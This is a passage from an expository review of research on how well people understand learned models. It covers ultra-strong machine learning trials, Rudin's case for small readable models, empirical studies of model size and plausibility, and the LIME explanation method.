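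Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The result is clear, but the size of the gain depends partly on how they scored the test. Five questions offered "true" and "false" and two offered four possible answers, so someone who guessed every time would average 3 out of 7. Students who had only the examples scored well below that, probably because many ticked "don't know", which the questionnaire allowed. Compared with guessing, the rules added about one or two correct answers rather than three and a half.

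The task also suited the machine. The examples contained no errors, Metagol had found exactly the right rules, and the concept was one that every student already knew under another name. The experiment shows that some concepts are hard for people to find in data but fairly easy to use once someone states them.

### Explanations that make people worse

If studying a program can raise people's performance, it might also lower it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore define the effect of an explanation as a difference:

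E = (accuracy after studying the machine's explanation) − (accuracy after studying the examples alone)

The explanation is beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if E is below zero. This measure expresses Michie's ultra-strong criterion as a subtraction, and the later trials use it too.

They used a strategy for noughts and crosses that a program called MIPlain had learned. Its rules refer to a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player first makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, choosing one that makes two pairs possible on the next turn.

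Trials with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suspected that the adults already knew noughts and crosses too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players claim territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations are the same, but players no longer see them as lines.

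The researchers recruited 90 online workers for the new game and analysed 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then faced the first 15 again, rotated and flipped. During training, both groups found out which moves were right. One group also got an explanation in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from MIPlain's rules.

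The explanations helped people in positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference in positions that could be won in one. In positions that took three moves to win, the group with explanations got worse after receiving them (p = 0.005). The explanation of the three-move win was correct, and the strategy always works. Ai and colleagues think people remembered only part of the strategy and did worse using that part than they would have done without it.

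They explain the three results with a cognitive window, a version of Michie's human window whose limits can be calculated. For learning, they predict that an explanation will do harm when there are more possible programs than a group of people can search. If a learning system builds rules from m templates and p relations, with at most j conditions per rule, there are m × p^(1+j) possible rules and (m × p^(1+j))ⁿ possible programs of n rules. MIPlain had four templates, two relations and at most two conditions per rule, so there were 32 possible rules. These make about a million possible programs of four rules and 34 billion of seven rules, the length of the three-move strategy.

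The other limit is that an explanation is not expected to help if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate the effort of applying a rule by counting the symbols that a person has to keep in mind at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, and finding one legal move on a particular board adds up to 34. This limit fits the one-move wins, where a player only has to see which move completes a line.

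The trial is a weak test of the cognitive window, although the window explains the results well, because Ai and colleagues used the same trial to set the learning limit and to confirm that seven rules exceeded it. They took the limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, which suggested that online workers could manage about two rules and students about four. A better test would set the limit with one group and predict the results of another. The only student sample that played the Island Game was too small for this, since the analysis included nine people, only two of whom had taught themselves.

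None of the students gave a good written account of the three-move strategy, yet they chose the right move in about 70 percent of the three-move positions they were asked to describe. Michie had found the same gap between skill and description in experts. Under a performance measure, this skill counts as comprehension, although a person who cannot state a strategy would find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

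### The order of teaching

The definition makes comprehensibility depend on the group, and a group changes as it learns. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai and colleagues looked at whether learning to merge first helps people learn to sort. Merging combines two ordered rows into one ordered row, and a computer can sort a long list by repeatedly merging shorter ones. Participants ordered pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time.

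The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. They divided them into four groups of about 20. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first. Within each pair, one group received explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned. Nobody received an explanation of sorting.

Participants who learned merging first sorted the fruit more accurately in the final test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, whichever task came first. Ai and colleagues had predicted no gain in merging, because following the learned rules took no less effort than merging without them, but they had expected the explanations to improve sorting.

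The researchers did find some changes in how people sorted, by matching each person's comparisons to 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 13 used something like quicksort, an efficient method, at least once in the final test, up from seven in training. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number using something like merge sort rose from two to nine. These results are suggestive, but the groups were small and the researchers picked out the largest change in each group after trying several algorithms.

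The effect of order is a better-supported finding, and it complicates any claim that a program simply is or isn't comprehensible, since the same people might understand a program only after a lesson on one of its parts. Shapiro's structured induction builds a large decision from small named ones, and would presumably benefit from having the small ones taught first.

### Explanations written by language models

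Experts prepared the explanations in all these trials, and they would have to prepare new ones for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step with language models. The task was to find a single faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the gates that could be faulty in half. With four possible gates, a test that splits them two and two gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and three gives about 0.81 bits.

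A system learned this strategy as a logic program. Two language models trained on code then described the program in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation. Other models scored these explanations higher than the hand-made templates of the earlier trials, including the Island Game. The researchers checked the top quarter before choosing which to use, and found that some high-scoring explanations of one task were wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

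The study recruited 150 people online and analysed results from 144. Of these, 40 taught themselves from examples with feedback, 62 also received explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts instead. Everyone then chose tests for circuits and for two problems with a similar structure: a blocked water system and a number hidden in an ordered list.

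The researchers' preregistered main analysis found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The language models' explanations therefore gave no measurable gain over self-teaching and, for the participants as a whole, neither did the experts'.

The experts' explanations did seem to help some people. Among the 56 participants who did best on their first problem, those with expert explanations scored higher on circuits than those who taught themselves (p = 0.046 after correction) and than those with the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). Further divisions by reading time and difficulty produced similar differences for lists and water. These subgroup findings are exploratory and would have to be confirmed in a new trial, because dividing a sample in several ways after the main test has failed will usually produce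 some differences by chance.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' versions worked better because they were brief and kept to the main rule, while the models' versions were long and well organised. This is plausible and fits the cognitive window, but the trial did not vary length separately from authorship. The language models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well write explanations that teach better. Their explanations would have to be tested on people, because the judges' high ratings in this trial were not accompanied by any gain for learners.

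### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Michie's criteria assume that a system has to express its knowledge in symbols before it can teach. A study of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, suggests this step may not be necessary. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its knowledge is in the weights of a neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract from this network chess ideas that people did not have, and to teach them to four grandmasters.

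The study's earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method in detail. Before each move, AlphaZero searches many possible lines of play. The researchers compared the line it chose with worse ones and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the chosen line. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

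They then tried to teach each candidate concept to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

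| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players had 12 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth had 16 and improved by only one. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

The study had no control group. No grandmaster practised on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or studied lines unrelated to the concepts, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero plays. The grandmasters also solved different puzzles before and after seeing the lines, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Without a comparison between taught and self-taught players, the study cannot show that AlphaZero meets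 Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The results are still encouraging evidence that grandmasters can learn something from a network that has no readable rules.

The players' comments help explain what they did and did not learn. One player missed AlphaZero's idea in all four puzzles for one concept before the lesson, then found it in two of four new ones afterwards. For another concept, giving up material to gain space, a player found the right move before the lesson and a wrong one after it. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it, perhaps because it went against familiar principles such as getting the king to safety early. These answers were scored as failures, though the players had seen the idea.

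### A reader who reproduces the fault

Performance tests measure whether people can use what a model has learned. To find the model's faults, people also need to notice when what it has learned is wrong. The grandparent program shows how much these two abilities can differ.

Suppose the learning system had missed the fourth rule, the one for a mother whose child is a father. The remaining three rules would not classify anyone's father's mother as a grandparent. In the family tree that the students saw, Mary is the mother of Harry, who is Jo's father, so a reader who applies the three rules perfectly will answer that p does not hold between Mary and Jo. The reader will also find only one grandparent for Bob, his grandfather Bill, and leave out his grandmother Alice. The answers to the other five questions stay the same.

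If the researchers score these answers against the program, as C(S, P) requires, the reader gets seven out of seven. The program then counts as perfectly comprehensible, and the reader has reproduced its fault. A second reader might guess that the program is about grandparents and answer from ordinary knowledge. Some students in a pilot study seem to have worked this way, writing meaningful names beside the rules before they answered. This reader says that p holds between Mary and Jo, which is true of real grandparents, and gets only five out of seven for comprehension, but, like the first reader, does not report a fault.

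Machine-aided comprehension is better in this respect because it measures accuracy on the real concept. The first reader now scores five out of seven and the second scores seven. But a careless reader of the full program could also score five. An expert who wants to repair the program needs to know whether the mistake was in the rules or in the reading, which can't be determined from the score.

A small test can also miss the fault. None of the seven questions depends on the two rules in which the person in the middle is a mother, so if either rule were missing, a perfect reader would still get full marks under both scoring methods. The definition requires new cases chosen at random, which would eventually reveal the missing rule. But the rule for a mother's mother accounts for only two of the 16 grandparent pairs in the tree, so revealing its absence could take many questions.

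Everyone knows the right answers to questions about grandparents, but the pneumonia project had only its hospitals' records to go by. A doctor who learned the asthma rule would probably predict the deaths in those records more accurately than before. By Michie's ultra-strong criterion, this would count as successful teaching, even though the rule was dangerous for deciding admissions. The AlphaZero study has a milder version of this problem. It treated AlphaZero's own move as correct, so a grandmaster who picked up one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have appeared to improve.

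Measuring how well people find faults in a program would require a standard of correctness that comes from neither the program nor its training data. Experimenters can get one by deliberately putting faults into some programs. They would then give people a mix of faulty and sound programs, without revealing which is which, and ask them to judge each one and point out anything wrong or missing.

The score would have to count false alarms as well as successes. Someone who rejects nine out of ten faulty programs has not shown that they can tell faulty programs from sound ones if they also reject nine out of ten sound programs. A simple score is the proportion of faulty programs a person rejects minus the proportion of sound programs they reject, which is zero in this case.

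Michie's comparison with self-taught people would also need a counterpart. People who read the program should do better than people who see only its answers, but they might not. Anyone who knows the family can ask the three-rule program whether Mary is Jo's grandparent, see that the answer is wrong and conclude that the program has a fault, without reading any rules. Reading them would mainly help people work out which rule is missing, or notice the gap when nobody has thought to ask about Mary.

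## The view that models should be small and readable

The simplest argument for making learned models short is that a person can hold a short model in mind, check each part against what they know and see what is missing. A missing rule is easier to notice in a program of three rules than in one of three hundred. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, the best-known defender of this view, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read instead of opaque models with explanations attached.

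### Rudin's case

Rudin defines an interpretable model as one that meets constraints suited to its subject. These constraints vary from one subject to another, and small size is only one of them. When the data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, the useful constraint is usually sparsity, which means using few variables or conditions. Like Michie, she favors this because people's short-term memory is limited.

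Her main example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score that requires more than 130 facts about a person. An algorithm called CORELS learned this rule list from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
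- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives. A defence lawyer can see in seconds which rule applied and whether the court had the right age and record. The lawyer can also see that the list does not use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS does not use it either, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know this. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1 percent of answers wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

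The list's own faults are just as easy to see. It predicts arrest for every man under 21, even those with no prior offences, and a judge who finds that unfair can object without any statistics.

The example is weaker evidence about complex models than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The list shows that courts did not need a long, secret questionnaire. Rudin cites other comparisons to show that complicated learned models do no better. These found interpretable and standard methods about equally accurate at predicting recidivism.

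She makes the same claim about structured data in general. When the data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. The pneumonia results fit this claim, as do those of a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize.

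Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using sources that included repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team made significant gains by reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and training again. A comparison of algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this benefit.

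Finally, Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the black box. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. An explanation can also match every prediction and still give the wrong reasons. In the data Rudin studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation might attribute a prediction to race when the model used only age and criminal history.

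### Many good models

Rudin gives a technical reason to expect that accurate, readable models often exist. Her argument uses what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on a dataset is within, say, one percentage point of the best achievable. The name refers to Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Rudin argues that a finite dataset cannot settle which of many different models is right, so the set of models with near-best accuracy is often large, and its members disagree about individual cases. A large and varied set probably includes some models that simpler ones can closely imitate. Those simpler models would be nearly as accurate, so they would belong to the set too. As evidence that such sets are often large, she points out that very different algorithms tend to score about the same on the same data.

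The argument is weakest at "probably", since a set could contain countless accurate models that are all complicated. If an outcome depended on whether an even number of twenty switches were on, no short list of rules about individual switches would predict it. Medical and court records are unlikely to be that hard to model simply, but the argument still doesn't guarantee that a search for a short model will succeed; it only gives a reason to try. Rudin accepts that the search can be hard, but thinks it is worth the analysts' time when decisions are important. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

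If many models are equally good, a small change in the data or the algorithm can produce a completely different one. Rudin considers this useful, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. An expert who objects to a rule might easily refine the model by switching to an equally accurate one without that rule. But having many equally good models also makes it risky to infer what one model has learned by reading another. The pneumonia researchers made this inference when they assumed that their neural network had learned the asthma rule. That was reasonable because the pattern was so strong, but it would be less safe for a weak one.

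### Images and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to tabular data. She concedes that sparsity makes no sense for the pixels of an image. A rule that used only three pixels would be short, but no pixel has a meaning of its own, and an object can appear anywhere in the picture.

Rudin answers by defining interpretability differently for images. Bird experts explain an identification by pointing to parts of the bird, so she and her colleagues built networks that compare parts of pictures. During training, the network selects parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by a weighted sum of how closely the picture's parts resemble these prototypes. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

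These networks are more readable than ordinary ones, but they are not small. A person can see that the network matched one head to another, but not why the two heads count as alike, because the measure of similarity is learned. If the network were matching the blurred background behind both heads, the display might look similar.

Text raises the same difficulty. A word's contribution depends on the words around it, so a passage can't be reduced to a short list of variables like age and prior offences. No one has a rule list that can do what a large language model does. The case for small models therefore applies to many decisions in hospitals, courts and banks, but not to large language models.

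### How to measure size

Even for rules and trees, there are several ways to measure size. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) reports that researchers usually compare decision trees by their number of nodes or leaves, and rule sets by their number of rules or conditions. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines the size of a rule set as the total number of conditions, plus one for the default that applies when no rule fits. CORELS counts only rules, so the recidivism list has a size of 3. Under the 2025 definition, its five conditions would give it a size of 6.

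The choice matters more for larger models. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) measures a model's size by multiplying its number of rules by the average number of conditions per rule. Averaged over ten datasets, the result is about 24 for the paper's own method, 31 for the established rule learner RIPPER, and 229 and 1,069 for the standard tree learners CART and C4.5. People call all of these readable types of model, but nobody could keep the thousand or so conditions of an average C4.5 model in mind.

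Description length, a more general measure, is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to list the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a simple tree misclassifies 20 of 100 cases and a larger tree misclassifies 5. Identifying the 20 cases takes about 69 bits, and identifying the 5 takes about 26. The larger tree is therefore better by this measure if it takes fewer than 43 extra bits to describe.

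Bibal and Frénay point out that a model's size depends on the code used to write it down. A short description is also not always easy to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn except those leading to a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions are brief, but most drivers would prefer a longer list of street names.

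None of these counts works well for comparing models of different types. A tree with 20 leaves and an additive model with 20 graphs both have a size of 20, but they are not necessarily equally easy to understand.

### Trading size against error

A learner can include size in what it tries to minimise. Rudin gives the general form:

(1/n) Σ 1[f misclassifies case i] + λ × size(f)

The first term is the proportion of the n training cases that model f gets wrong. The second is a penalty on size, where λ is the extra error one would accept to make the model one unit smaller. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the training cases.

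Suppose a learner is choosing between three trees, with 2, 5 and 20 leaves. The last three columns give each tree's total score, and the learner picks the tree with the lowest.

| Leaves | Training error | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.182 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.145 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 11% | 0.130 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

With a very small penalty λ per leaf, the learner chooses the tree with 20 leaves. At 0.01 it chooses the one with 5 leaves, and at 0.02 the one with 2. Going from 5 leaves to 20 removes 3 percentage points of error, or 0.2 points per leaf, so the learner prefers the 5-leaf tree to the 20-leaf tree once λ exceeds 0.002.

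Finding the best model under this formula is hard because there are too many candidates to try them all. Older methods such as CART and C4.5 add one condition at a time and prune later. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions when 5 would be just as accurate. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without examining them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

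A related method produces scoring systems like those doctors use. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years from five yes-or-no facts. Four of them, such as being 18 to 24 at release, each add a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. Anyone can add up the score without a computer. The predicted risk rises from 11.9 percent at a score of −1 to 95.3 percent at 4, with each point multiplying the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

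The penalty on size can also improve prediction. Without it, a learner can fit its training data perfectly by writing a separate rule for every case, and it will then predict new cases badly. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, performance improved as the number of rules rose from 5 to 15, then levelled off and was lower at 30. Better prediction is therefore a good reason to limit size, but it is not evidence that people understand smaller models better.

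### Are smaller models easier to understand?

By 2000, researchers had for years been using a model's size to measure its comprehensibility, without testing that measure on people. That year the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible". Nor had anyone shown that size was the only thing that mattered.

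Alex Freitas, another computer scientist, added further objections in a 2014 position paper, and Bibal and Frénay summarise two of them. The first is that counting nodes measures only a model's form, not what its conditions mean to the reader. The second is that experts may reject a model because it is too simple. A doctor can easily follow a tree with three nodes but may refuse to believe that a diagnosis depends on so little.

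By then, researchers had begun to run the missing studies. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave business students models in several forms. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With larger models, they made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. They did best with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid so that exactly one entry fits each case. The students had no experience with any of the forms, so the result may not apply to people who read trees every day.

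Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students which of two models was easier to understand. Six algorithms had produced the models from two small datasets, one about labour contracts and one about prescribing contact lenses. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models easier to understand for labour contracts, which they knew something about, and smaller ones easier for contact lenses. The extra steps in the larger models may have helped when the students could connect them to things they already knew.

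Later writers have used this study to support both sides. Fürnkranz and colleagues list it as evidence for larger models. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) cites it as finding that complexity makes models harder to understand. The two papers also report different numbers of students, 100 and 50. It is safest to treat the result as a sign that familiarity can change the effect of size.

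Piltaver and colleagues ran a more detailed study of their own. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, a subject everyone knew. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Of the 69 data-mining researchers, staff and students who took part, 52 finished. They did four kinds of task with the trees and then gave their opinions of them:

| Task | Correct answers |
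|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Work out what would have to change for the animal to fall in another class | 87.7% |
| Find an unusual property, such as a bird that cannot fly | 72.8% |

People's ratings of how hard a tree was to comprehend had a correlation of 0.97 with its number of leaves, compared with 0.88 for its number of nodes and 0.57 for its depth. Over 90 percent found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. This is the evidence Pazzani had asked for, at least for small trees, but it comes from ratings of only 11 trees.

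The most important factor in how well people used the trees was how far down they had to read to answer a question. In the classification task, reading further significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16. Size had less effect. More leaves made people slower at the harder questions but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. A reader who wants one answer can ignore most of the tree, so a large tree with its common cases near the top may be easier to use than a smaller one that puts them further down.

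Presentation mattered too. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred the tree with 4 leaves to the one with 10 by an average of 1.92 points. They preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Redrawing a model may therefore help its readers as much as shrinking it, with no loss of accuracy.

Of the four tasks, finding an unusual property is the closest to diagnosis, because the reader has to notice something odd in the tree. It was the hardest task, and experience made a large difference, with experts right 89 percent of the time and students 64 percent. The number of leaves also seemed to matter more here, since people had to look through most of the tree. Small size may therefore matter more for finding faults than for making predictions. But there were only eight such questions, and each specified the class of animal to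 examine.

Size also combines several kinds of complexity that experimenters can vary separately. Lage and colleagues (2019) asked people to reproduce a model's calculations. Their experiments varied three of these, which Sokol and Vogt (2023) list in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* as the length of an explanation, the number of new concepts it introduces, and how often concepts recur. A rule with four familiar conditions and a rule with the single condition "frailty", which is defined elsewhere by four others, might count as equally long, but the second requires the reader to learn a concept first.

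How the rules are connected also affects how easy a model is to read. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) argued that unordered sets of rules are more interpretable than lists, because a reader can take each rule separately. In a list, the fifth rule applies only when the first four do not. Their learning method minimised overlap between rules as well as the number of rules and conditions. The order of the rules makes no difference in the recidivism list, because all three predict arrest.

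People can also misread a model that is small and fully visible. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues (2022) in which people tended to pick the variable at the top of a decision tree as the most important, but a variable lower down may determine more of the predictions.

### Ease, preference and plausibility

These studies measured different things under similar names. Huysmans and colleagues mainly measured how quickly and correctly people could apply a model. Allahyari and Lavesson collected opinions about which model was more understandable. Piltaver and colleagues did both, and found that model size had a clearer effect on opinions and speed than on mistakes.

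How easy people find a model can differ from how accurately they use it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of presenting models for loans and online fraud. One was a pruned monomial, a formula that multiplies variables together. The other three were simplified rules, one "directional" and two based on points. People correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction in 92 to 100 percent of answers, whichever form they saw, but they found all three simplified rules easier than the formula.

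Preferences differed by profession. People who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57 percent of assessments and a points-based rule in 29 percent. AI and machine learning researchers chose a points-based rule in 72 percent and the directional rule in 18 percent, although the directional rule lost less accuracy. The comprehension question was evidently too easy to distinguish between the types of rule, so a harder one might also have revealed differences in how people used them.

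Fürnkranz and colleagues add a third quality, plausibility, which is how likely someone is to accept a model as a satisfactory explanation. They distinguish it from comprehensibility, which they and Muggleton and colleagues define by how few mistakes people make when applying the model. For example, one rule predicts a high quality of life in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics. Another predicts it in cities that have at least 22 companies or organisations and where at least one musical record was made. Both rules are easy to apply, but people found the first much more convincing.

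They tested whether shorter rules are more plausible by asking online workers to choose the more plausible of two rules that differed in length but covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair about mushrooms, one rule used only smell and the other had four conditions, including broad gills and a brown spore print. They collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people over five experiments, including 1,002 judgments for the basic test of length.

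| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (p = 0.23) |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 (p = 0.002) |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (p = 0.84) |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) |

People preferred longer rules for two of the four subjects and had no clear preference for the other two. The mushroom result is less certain than its p-value makes it look, because the analysis treats the 250 judgments as independent even though they concern only ten pairs.

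Some of the preference for length came from misunderstanding the word "and". In ordinary speech, "friends and colleagues" can mean everyone who is either, so an extra condition may seem to make a rule cover more. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with workers who first had to recognise that a rule with contradictory conditions could not apply to anything. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms, and from 11 to 31 percent for cities. Many people apparently could not read even a short rule reliably.

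Another experiment told people how many cases each rule covered and what proportion of them it got right. People preferred rules with a higher proportion right (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of cases made no significant difference (−0.08). A rule that is right for 29 of 55 films could therefore seem slightly better than one that is right for 518 of 995, although the second figure is much more reliable.

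The participants were not experts, and the researchers chose subjects in which people would have to rely on common sense. But experts may also like detail. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, doctors rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. This preference might reflect real knowledge, since a doctor who sees more evidence can check a diagnosis more thoroughly. But plausibility is a poor guide to whether a model is sound. A long rule that describes a typical poisonous mushroom may convince people more than a short one about its smell, even if both make the same mistakes.

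### Monotonicity

If experts reject a model because it contradicts what they know, making it smaller won't help, but building some of their knowledge into the learner can. A monotonicity constraint, for example, allows the prediction to move in only one direction as a variable increases. A bank might require that more missed payments never lower an applicant's predicted risk of default. Without the constraint, even a tree with only five leaves might lose a loan officer's trust by giving people with four missed payments a lower risk than people with three. This could happen if the few applicants with four missed payments in the training data happened to repay.

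Pazzani and colleagues (2001) found that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected such constraints. To produce these rules, they made a rule learner ignore any condition that usually goes with a different outcome from the one the rule predicts. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) treats agreement with existing knowledge as a separate quality, called justifiability. It classifies the kinds of constraint experts might impose, proposes a measure of how well a model meets them, and applies it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company.

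A monotonicity constraint can also apply to models too large to read, so a bank could be sure of this one property without understanding the rest of the model. But experts can only impose constraints they think of, and a constraint can hide the evidence of a deeper fault. Suppose the pneumonia project had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk. The records linked asthma to lower risk, so the learner would probably have given it no effect, which still understates the danger. The strange rule would have disappeared, along with the clue that the records reflected how hospitals treated their patients. The models might then have gone into use with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain still in them.

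## The view that explaining individual results is enough

Many of the most accurate models are too large for anyone to read, and for photographs and text there may be no small model that is accurate enough. Those who favour explaining individual results argue that most people who rely on a model don't need to understand all of it. A doctor deciding about one patient needs the reasons for that patient's prediction, and can ignore how the model would handle other patients.

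*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. The explanation for one patient lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows about flu, so this short list is enough to help her decide whether to accept the prediction. Such lists can also reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. In one known case, patients' ID numbers correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and the test data. A model that used them would score well, but anyone who saw "patient ID" among its reasons would know that something was wrong.

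Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start instead with the person affected by a decision. Someone refused a loan may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. Wachter and colleagues argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. Even the very small network they trained to predict law students' grades had 941 weights, and a list of them would not help a student do anything.

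Explanation methods that only need to query a model work on any model, so a bank can keep using its most accurate model. Rudin would have the bank first look for an equally accurate model that is readable.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a small readable model to the large model's behaviour around a single case. It first describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many copies of the case, each with some parts removed at random, and runs every copy through the large model. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the large model's outputs from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and using no more than a set number of parts. The coefficients of this linear model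 are the explanation.

Formally, the explanation of case x is the model g, out of a class of readable models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the large model, Ω(g) is a penalty on the complexity of g, and L measures how badly g matches f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of parts present or absent. D is the distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight πₓ falls with distance. The formula resembles the one Rudin uses to balance error against size, but it measures disagreement with the large model rather than with the facts. So if the large model is wrong about a patient, a good explanation should reproduce that error.

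Suppose a flu model gives a probability of 0.90 to a patient with a fever and a cough. Each symptom can be kept or removed, so there are only four versions of the patient, and LIME can query the model once for each. Suppose also that σ is set so that removing a symptom halves the weight.

| Fever | Cough | Model's output | Weight | Explanation's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
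| yes | no | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| no | no | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

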